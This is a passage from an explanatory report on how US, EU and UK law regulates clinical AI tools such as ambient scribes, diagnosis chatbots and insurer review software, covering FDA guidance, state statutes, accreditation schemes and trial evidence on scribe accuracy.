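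The FDA also did not define "clinically appropriate", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, so developers have to work from examples. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test qualifies for enforcement discretion. It no longer qualifies if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because the decision becomes urgent. The FDA came closest to a definition in saying that software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor may offer just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

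Another example fits the condition less well. The FDA would leave alone software that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, though doctors often consider two or three antibiotics reasonable for the same infection. Either the FDA means to apply the condition loosely, or it has in mind only patients for whom one drug is clearly right. A developer cannot tell which, so it would be wise to record why it thinks a single answer is justified.

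### Four tools, classified

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. If it only records what the doctor and patient said, it documents the consultation and does not diagnose or treat anything. Recording audio does not change this, because the FDA's rule on signals concerns equipment that measures the body for a medical purpose, and the scribe's microphone captures speech for the record. A scribe that analysed the patient's cough for signs of pneumonia would be measuring the body for a medical purpose, so the rule would apply.

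The harder case is a scribe that adds something nobody said, such as "probable pneumonia, start doxycycline", because that is decision support and has to meet the four criteria. The closest FDA example is software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a report summary with a diagnostic recommendation drawn from guidelines. The FDA extends its discretion to that software as long as the radiologist reviews, revises and finalises the text. The scribe's maker could probably claim the same discretion if the scribe shows its sources and the illness is not an emergency. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that some of the new examples could affect the use of language models for summaries.

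A chatbot sold to doctors for suggesting diagnoses can stay outside the definition of a medical device. For example, it meets all four criteria for exclusion if a doctor types in symptoms, a temperature and some laboratory results and receives a ranked list of possible conditions with links to guidelines. If it gave a single diagnosis, it would need the FDA to exercise enforcement discretion. The same chatbot would fall within the definition if the doctor uploaded a heart tracing, because the software would be analysing a signal, or asked about crushing chest pain in the emergency department, because the decision would be too urgent. A supplier that wants to stay outside the definition therefore has to restrict what the product accepts and answers. A disclaimer alone would be weak protection if the product handles those cases well and the sales staff mention it.

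A tool that reads scans is a device because it analyses medical images. This is true whether it produces a measurement, a list of options or a fluent report, and even if a radiologist checks every word. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, and most of them analyse images.

A symptom chatbot for patients cannot use the exclusion for decision support, because its user is not a health care professional. It may still escape regulation if it offers only general health information or comes under another FDA policy. The 2022 guidance had already dropped an earlier proposal of leniency towards decision support for patients and caregivers (Arnold & Porter, 2022). A separate FDA policy on mobile apps extends enforcement discretion to software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. A chatbot that holds an open conversation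 and tells a patient that she has a chest infection and can wait until Monday to see a doctor goes well beyond a checklist, and is probably a device if its maker offers it for that purpose.

| Tool | Usual US position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | Not a device if it only documents the visit | Adding its own diagnosis or treatment, or analysing the patient's voice for disease |
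| Diagnosis chatbot for doctors | Not a device if it lists options, shows its basis and avoids urgent decisions | Images, signals, urgent cases, or a single answer outside the FDA's discretion |
| Scan reader | Device | Working only from the radiologist's written findings |
| Symptom chatbot for patients | Probably a device if it assesses the individual | Giving only general information, or qualifying under another FDA policy |

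### The first cleared device with a patient-facing language model

The FDA has cleared at least one device that contains generative AI. In June 2026 UpDoc announced clearance of what it calls the first software device with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA had cleared it in December 2025. The agency's 510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary describes a product that gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions "based on a healthcare provider-specified treatment plan".

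UpDoc's language model does not choose the insulin dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes a conversational service that talks to the patient and a separate clinical service. Clinicians set the dosing instructions, glucose targets and safety protocols, and fixed algorithms then calculate the dose. The FDA's database accordingly lists UpDoc under ["Calculator, Drug Dose"]().

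The clearance also covers a predetermined change control plan, which lets UpDoc make certain planned changes without a new submission, according to the FDA's clearance letter.

MedTech Dive, a trade publication, nevertheless wrote in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". Taken literally, this contradicts FDA records. It is closer to the truth for clinical advice, because UpDoc's clearance does not show that the FDA would accept a dose or diagnosis that a language model had generated itself.

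### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 26 questions. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA took years to issue its main guidance.

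The paper's central idea is to place each function on two axes. The first describes what the function does. At the lowest level it gives information without pushing the user towards an action, as a cardiovascular risk score does. At the next level it directs action, for example by urging someone to seek emergency care. At the third it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest it acts alone. The second axis describes the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

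Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports examples of how risk varies with what the software does. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising a patient whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, carries a lot, even though the software only gives advice in each case. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

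The FDA would judge how directive a response is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a pointed instruction less directive. It would look at whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and drift into telling the patient what to do. Tools for patients might rank higher on the consequence axis because patients are less able to spot errors. Sending everybody to the emergency department would also count as a harm.

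*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the international standard for device risk management, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. Less human oversight makes it more likely that an error will reach the patient. Covington notes that the grid does not help a developer decide whether its software is a device, specify how much evidence any position requires, or correspond to the three existing device classes.

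### Testing software as if it were a trainee

Conventional software testing checks known inputs against expected outputs. In a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights, the FDA suggests that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. The alternative is a competency-based approach, modelled on how doctors are trained and licensed. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every patient she might meet, so they sample her knowledge, supervisors watch her work, and the profession keeps reassessing her.

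Benchmarking, the equivalent of the examination, means running large numbers of test cases through the finished product without involving patients. The FDA proposes ten elements and would choose among them according to the device's use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Timely escalation as a conversation develops, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
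| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift; excessive refusal also fails |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no premature diagnosis |
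| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear language, empathy, no coercion, and users' tendency to over-trust |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Consistency across repeated runs, rephrasing and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy |
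| Agents | Acting safely | Planning within limits, noticing tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps |

Companies would fix the test's scope, scoring rules, judges and pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The judges, one of which could be a language model, would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. A device could match the median clinician and still fall well short of the panel's consensus.

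Because benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in a real clinic, the FDA would add clinical confirmation. The least demanding method is to run the device on past patients' data. Developers could also run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden from clinicians (shadow deployment), test it in conversations with actors trained to play patients, or have clinicians review its work on real cases. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, would be the most demanding method, and the FDA would not require one for every device.

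Sample size is a serious difficulty, and the FDA asks for advice on it. A symptom chatbot with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of handling 300 test emergencies without missing any. A test with no misses in 300 emergencies therefore supports only a miss rate below roughly 1 per cent, at the usual level of confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 emergencies without a miss, and the cases would have to resemble those that real patients bring.

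Lenz argues that pass marks should follow from the requirements a company sets when it designs the device, but that the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for software with variable outputs. Lenz also doubts that the new names "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" help, since they essentially describe the verification and validation that manufacturers already do.

### Monitoring, foundation models and agents

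Testing before sale has limits, so the paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty at that stage in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a gradual decline in performance.

Innolitics strongly favours requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one population, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. The firm sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, who would save money before launch under this approach. Lenz is more cautious because the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, and the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to accept this trade even where its own guidance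 allows it. Monitoring also misses errors that leave no record. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient who then goes to a different hospital, the manufacturer may never learn of the mistake.

Most companies will build their devices on another company's general-purpose foundation model. The FDA would evaluate the finished device as patients or clinicians use it. However, the model's developer may change the model without involving the device maker, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well. A device maker can partly protect itself with a contract that guarantees notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version, and it can repeat its benchmarks after each update.

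The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which a model developer would confidentially give the agency details of the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's policy on updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to provide evidence for its own product. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Developers of general models earn most of their money outside medicine, so the incentive would probably have to come from device makers choosing suppliers that file.

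The FDA proposes no separate framework for agentic AI, which takes actions as well as producing text. Some agents, such as those that only write documentation or contact patients, may not be devices. For those that are, the FDA asks whether planning several steps ahead and using outside tools call for extra evaluation. An agent that drafts an insulin order for a nurse to approve and one that sends the order to the pharmacy might use the same model, but they would be at different levels on the activity axis.

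### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from the professional society for regulatory affairs (RAPS). The sharpest practical conflict is over who is responsible for errors. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. In *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, the American Medical Association, the largest US organisation of doctors, calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Almost every commenter could accept that position, but they disagree about which tools are risky.

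The US Chamber of Commerce is a business federation whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to plan tests and manage risk, but opposes using them to decide a device's legal class or route to market. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could now describe similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries on the grid would tempt manufacturers to design around them instead of reducing risk.

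The Chamber rejects the assumption that a tool is riskier simply because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The example is fair, but it mostly shows that the activity axis already separates the two. The FDA's point is that patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer, and this remains true when two tools give the same advice, one to a nurse and the other to a patient such as Ruth Hall.

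The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which in its view implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather have companies demonstrate defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a case needs escalation. Much of the FDA's list of ten elements already consists of such tasks, so the dispute is partly about wording. The dispute would become substantive if a good overall score allowed a device to perform tasks that nobody had tested individually.

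The Chamber and the provider groups disagree about human review. The Chamber wants the FDA to take account of any qualified person who reviews the output before clinical action, which would lower a device's risk rating and reduce the evidence its maker needs. Provider groups do not want a doctor's involvement to shift responsibility onto the doctor. If the FDA required less testing because a doctor checks the output, the doctor would have to catch the errors that testing missed.

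Opinions on monitoring were already divided before this paper appeared. In comments on an earlier FDA request, the device industry group AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements and preferred existing quality rules, Healthcare Dive reported. The American Hospital Association warned that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to manage complex AI, according to 24x7. Accepting less testing in return for more monitoring would therefore depend on work that AdvaMed does not want the FDA to require universally and that some hospitals may not have the staff to do.

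### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no counterpart to the American exclusion for decision support. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Such software is still a device if it shows a list of options or explains the basis of a recommendation. Official guidance does exclude software that only stores or transmits data or performs a simple search.

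Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the software's class. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least Class IIa. It rises to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers of devices in Class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products against the rules. AI devices that need this certificate are also classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act.

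The diagnosis chatbot for doctors, which might need no FDA clearance, would therefore need an outside certificate in Germany. At least one company, the German firm Validated Medical Information, has obtained one. In 2025 it announced Class IIb certification for Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool that answers clinicians' questions from a curated medical library. The scan reader and the symptom chatbot would also need certificates. A scribe would not be a device if it only transcribed, but it could be one if it interpreted the consultation.

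Manufacturers have long complained that Rule 11 puts simple software in too high a risk class. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed many changes to the device rules, including a revision of Rule 11 that would move some of this software to lower classes. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal, and the current Rule 11 applies until they adopt a new one.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies 2002 regulations derived from older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. Under the British rules, much stand-alone software falls into Class I, so its manufacturer declares that it complies and registers it with the MHRA without needing an outside certificate. The MHRA has planned for several years to move higher-risk software into stricter classes. It has already strengthened the monitoring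 and incident-reporting duties that apply after sale, through regulations that took effect in June 2025.

British authorities are stricter than the FDA about ambient scribes. In April 2025 NHS England, which runs England's health service, advised that software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but that using generative AI to summarise the consultation probably makes it one. It told NHS organisations to require at least Class I registration for summarising software. Ruth Hall's doctor in Boston could use a summarising scribe that the FDA has never considered, while a doctor in Birmingham would need a registered one, though Class I registration relies on the manufacturer's own declaration.

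The MHRA is also testing AI products under supervision before it settles the rules. Its AI Airlock programme lets selected companies work through regulatory problems with the agency. The second round, announced in 2025, included clinical note-taking. In September 2025 the agency set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework during 2026.

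## Duties of clinicians, hospitals and health insurers that use AI

Device law mainly governs the company that makes a scribe or a chatbot. Other rules cover the doctor who signs a note that omits Ruth Hall's penicillin allergy, the hospital that bought the scribe and the insurer that reviews her claim. These rules apply whether or not the software is a device. Some, such as negligence law, long predate computers, while others are state statutes passed since 2024 specifically to address AI.

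### Malpractice and professional standards

To win a malpractice claim, Ruth Hall would have to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent colleague, and injured her as a result. A missed allergy makes this fairly easy to show, because competent doctors check for allergies before they prescribe. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, said in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its output. The hospital and doctors' groups that want developers to answer for errors are therefore asking for a change in who is responsible.

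Software that recommends a diagnosis creates a harder problem, because a doctor can be wrong either to follow or to ignore its advice. Courts have decided few such cases. They rely on expert witnesses to describe competent practice, so the standard they apply will shift as more doctors use these tools.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest how real juries might react. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received AI advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care, but not for rejecting advice to depart from it. Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2025 that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if AI had detected it than if AI had missed it too. The participants read short descriptions and heard no expert testimony, so the direction of these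 effects is more useful than their size.

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it bought an AI tool to summarise patient records without asking how the supplier had tested it, or ignored staff who reported that the summaries left out allergies. A 2024 US federal rule under the Affordable Care Act added a duty to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from the use of decision support tools. Hospitals can try to recover their losses from the supplier, but the contract may cap what the supplier owes.

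According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), the state's Civil Code bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The bill it analyses would stop hospitals and developers from arguing that a nurse's or doctor's failure to override the AI was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that can relieve a defendant of liability by breaking the link between its conduct and the injury. The bill would also forbid employers to retaliate against staff for overriding a tool or for following it. Nurses and labour unions backed the bill as it stood in April 2026, while associations of doctors, hospitals and insurers opposed it.

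### What hospital accreditors ask

Most American hospitals depend on Medicare payments, and one way to qualify for them is accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private nonprofit organisation. Its accreditation standards therefore have almost the force of regulation, but it also published voluntary guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies.

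The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* sets out seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. A hospital should put a named person with technical expertise in charge and keep its board informed. Before buying a summariser, it should ask how the supplier tested it and whether the supplier will check it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. After buying AI tools, it should test those that influence clinical decisions more often than those that handle paperwork. Ambient scribes are hard to place in either group, because they do paperwork that other clinicians later rely on to make decisions.

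The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance covers AI used for billing, scheduling and requests for insurers' approval, as well as products the FDA regulates. It recommends that hospitals tell patients, "when appropriate", if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant. It leaves hospitals to decide when these conditions are met.

In June 2026 CHAI released detailed playbooks, and days later the Joint Commission opened a voluntary certification based on the same approach. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that organisations can apply without being accredited. The certification does not cover individual products, and according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, it does not assess whether a particular use is appropriate. In July Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital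 network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification. The Joint Commission had reviewed the network's oversight, privacy safeguards, handling of bias, monitoring, patient education and staff training. The certificate suggests to patients that the network has a process for finding a faulty AI scribe, but it does not show how often the network's scribes make mistakes.

Other bodies have started similar schemes. URAC, another private accreditor, gave its first health care AI accreditations in August 2026 to the companies Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). None of these schemes binds a hospital that has not joined, but a patient's lawyer could cite the Joint Commission's advice as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

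The Joint Commission and CHAI's recommendation that hospitals send reports, with identities removed, to an independent body may matter most in the long run. A hospital that finds one missing allergy may treat it as a slip, but an organisation that receives fifty such reports can see a fault in the product. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes how ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organisation, opened its existing reporting network to AI errors and malfunctions in August 2026. Such reports show what kinds of failure occur but not how often, because nobody knows how many errors staff failed to notice or report.

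### Telling patients that AI wrote a message

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter or email, stays on screen throughout a chat or video, and comes at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills need no disclaimer. Licensing authorities can act against facilities and clinics that break the rule, and the state's medical boards can act against doctors. AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces the text in *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* (2024).

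The main exemption covers any message that a licensed provider has "read and reviewed". If a nurse reads an AI-drafted explanation of a patient's blood test before sending it, the clinic can leave out the disclaimer. This gives clinics a reason to check messages, but the law does not define an adequate review or require a record of one. A disclaimer in California therefore often means that no clinician has read the message. This is much more useful to know than that AI drafted it, but the required wording does not tell patients.

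Studies of patients' responses give limited support to the idea that AI labels protect them. In a 2024 experiment in *Nature Medicine*, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only the stated author. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when told that AI had written it, alone or with a doctor. At Duke University, Cavalier and colleagues (2025) showed more than 1,400 patients replies to messages about health questions. Patients preferred the AI-written replies by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but telling them that AI had written a reply reduced their satisfaction by about 0.1 points. Over 75 per cent were satisfied whatever they were told about who wrote it.

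The label in the *Nature Medicine* experiment made people warier of advice that was as good as the unlabelled version. Wariness protects patients only if it helps them reject wrong advice more often than right advice, and neither study tested that. A patient who distrusts a correct instruction to stop a medicine may be worse off for having seen the label. There is still good reason to disclose the use of AI, since patients may want to know who is writing to them. But instructions for reaching a human probably protect patients more than the disclaimer does, because a worried patient can act on them.

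### Refusing to pay for care

Insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, a process called utilisation review. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, restricts the use of AI in these reviews. According to *AI in Medicine* (2024), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, a licensed professional must still decide each health plan member's case individually. The law therefore became known as the Physicians Make Decisions Act.

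Under California's SB 1120, when a doctor asks a health insurer to approve a scan, the insurer may use AI to gather the patient's records, compare them with its criteria and even approve the scan. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other professional competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The tool cannot rely solely on data about other patients, and state regulators can inspect it. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime, according to the bill's text (California Legislature, 2025). The duties also extend to companies that plans hire to do the work, according to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024).

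A required human decision can be very quick. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an older automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. SB 1120 gives regulators better grounds to challenge such a practice, because a decision made in a second can hardly take account of a patient's history, but the law sets no minimum review time.

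State law also leaves out many patients. A federal statute, ERISA, generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who have employer coverage. Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, follows federal rules, which since 2024 have required plans to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

### Limits on AI therapy

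Illinois has gone beyond requiring disclosure and human review. A law in force since August 2025 bans anyone from offering therapy through AI to people in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records. AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations, make therapeutic decisions independently or detect clients' emotions, and the professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

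A therapist who wants an ambient scribe to record a session must also tell the client in writing what it is for and obtain written consent. A family doctor in Illinois does not need written consent under this law.

The ban exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A company that advertises an "AI therapist" in Illinois clearly breaks the law, but a person who tells a general chatbot about a divorce is probably not receiving therapy as the law defines it. The law therefore limits marketing and clinics more effectively than what people do at home. It may also remove a cheap source of help for people who cannot find a therapist. This concern is the main argument for Utah's more permissive approach, which regulates mental health chatbots.

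### Later laws and federal challenges

Other states have adopted variations on all three kinds of law.

| State and law | In force from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, with limits on selling users' data |
| Nevada AB 406 | July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as able to provide mental health care |
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Clinicians who use AI in diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell the patient |
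| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Insurers' AI must consider the individual patient and may not deny care |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Providers must tell patients that they use AI in a treatment, by the day of treatment except in emergencies |
| California AB 489 | January 2026 | AI products may not imply that they hold a health care licence |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must personally review a denial based on medical necessity |

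Unlike California's AB 3030, the Texas disclosure laws have no exemption for output that a clinician has reviewed.

California's legislature has also considered a broader rule for clinicians, AB 1979, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes as amended in July 2026. The bill would stop hospitals and clinics from using AI to perform clinical functions that legally require a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. An earlier version would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on decision support software. The amended version requires them only to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals retain their ability to exercise independent judgement. A hospital could meet that standard while giving its doctors too little time to use their judgement. Even so, the state hospital association and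 the health system Kaiser Permanente wanted further amendments, and Epic, which makes the records software many hospitals use, opposed the bill. AB 1979 would also extend California's medical confidentiality law to companies that sell health chatbots to consumers. HIPAA generally does not cover these companies.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have not removed these duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Court challenges under the presidential order of December 2025 are still possible. But laws on insurers and licensed professionals are probably harder to challenge than laws on model developers, because Congress has long left most insurance regulation and the licensing of doctors to the states.

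### Recording the consultation

Most of these duties apply in a single appointment when a doctor uses an ambient scribe. The scribe has to listen to the conversation to draft a note, and US law on recording varies by state. Federal law allows a recording if one party to the conversation agrees, so the doctor's consent is enough. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. Massachusetts bans secret recording, so Ruth Hall's doctor in Boston has to make sure she knows the scribe is on.

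California allows a person to claim $5,000 for each unlawful recording without proving financial loss, so a clinic that recorded 1,000 patients without consent could in principle owe $5 million. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that it had recorded his appointment without permission and that the note falsely stated that he had agreed. If an AI scribe's template can insert a sentence about consent, that sentence is very weak evidence that the patient agreed. Clinicians should ask for consent aloud and enter the answer themselves.

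NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows clinicians to rely on implied consent when they use an AI scribe for a patient's own care. They must still tell the patient at the start of the session, because scribes are new and patients cannot be expected to know about them. Patients can refuse without giving a reason, and the clinician must then take notes another way. If a patient lacks the capacity to decide and nobody can decide for them, the clinician considers any earlier objection and otherwise acts in the patient's best interests.

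### Signing the note

When a doctor signs an AI scribe's draft, it becomes part of the medical record. Later doctors treat the record as true, insurers pay claims based on it, and courts use it as evidence. If the draft describes an examination that never took place and the doctor signs it, the hospital may bill for that examination. Under the US False Claims Act, reckless disregard for the truth of a bill sent to Medicare can be enough for liability.

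NHS England tells clinicians to check an AI scribe's output every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. A doctor who signs twenty notes at the end of the day may not remember whether a particular patient mentioned penicillin. Clinicians can delete the recording and transcript after signing, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool. Prompt deletion protects privacy but destroys the best evidence of what the scribe left out. A hospital could keep a small random sample for a fixed period and compare it with the signed notes.

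NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which reached its third version in July 2026, also requires organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, assess the effect on data protection and monitor accuracy independently of the manufacturer. Pilots may last up to four months, and suppliers must still follow the rules during them. Organisations should check whether the scribe works for people with different accents and speech impairments, and whether any group of patients avoids care because of it. Organisations may still have to pay for harm the scribe causes, so NHS England advises them to set out suppliers' liability in their contracts. Its register of suppliers relies on self-certification and is not an endorsement.

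The same month, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, confirmed that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician's review are not medical devices. This replaces NHS England's stricter advice of April 2025, so the doctor in Birmingham may no longer need a registered product. Users are responsible for approving the output whether or not the product is a medical device. NHS England and the MHRA also ask boards to consider automation bias and to secure contractual rights to check performance when the supplier updates its model.

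### What the trials of scribes found

Two randomised trials published in 2025 provide the strongest evidence on whether AI scribes help doctors. In the larger one, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of working for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent about 9.5 per cent less time on each note than the comparison group. The difference for DAX Copilot was under 2 per cent and could easily have been due to chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which may have reduced the measured effect.

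Measures of strain improved more clearly. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors' ratings of their workload fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla, on a scale that runs to 400. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, so their hopes for the tool may have influenced their ratings.

In the other trial, Afshar and colleagues gave 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin a scribe made by Abridge, with groups starting at different, randomly assigned times over 24 weeks. Exhaustion and detachment from patients fell by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and clinicians spent roughly half an hour less a day on documentation. Professional fulfilment did not clearly improve.

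Studies without random assignment often report larger benefits. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days, among 263 clinicians in six health systems. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this fall came from the scribe. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that earlier studies found the greatest savings among heavy users, who typically used a scribe for at least 60 to 70 per cent of their notes. Heavy use may produce the savings, or the doctors who benefit most may keep using the scribe.

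In simulated primary care visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took 11.2 per cent of the visit with an AI scribe and 36.3 per cent without one, but the visits were not significantly shorter. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme at two emergency departments in which human scribes cut documentation time by 36 per cent. A hospital that already employs human scribes would therefore gain less from AI scribes than these trials suggest.

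The 2026 workload review estimates that AI scribes reduce documentation time by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average across studies. The uncertainty around that average ranges from a large reduction to a moderate increase, and most of the evidence concerns two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot. A hospital that buys a scribe can reasonably hope for less exhausted doctors, but it should measure the time savings itself before adding appointments to their schedules.

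Neither trial was designed to establish an error rate. Doctors in the larger one reported occasionally finding clinically significant inaccuracies, and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. Asgari and colleagues (2025), working at the scribe company Tortus, provide a better estimate. They had clinicians check 450 AI-written notes against the consultation transcripts. They found invented content in 1.47 per cent of the notes' sentences and judged 84 of those 191 errors major, or about one for every five notes. The notes also left out 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts, and 286 of those omissions were major, or roughly two for every three notes.

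The Tortus team was testing different prompts and models, and the better versions made fewer errors, so these figures do not describe current products. Omissions were still much more common than inventions, and a doctor reading a fluent draft is less likely to notice a missing allergy than a drug nobody prescribed. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals in August 2026. The body will examine how scribes contribute to patient harm and who is accountable for their safety, and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

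## How bank supervisors examine generative AI

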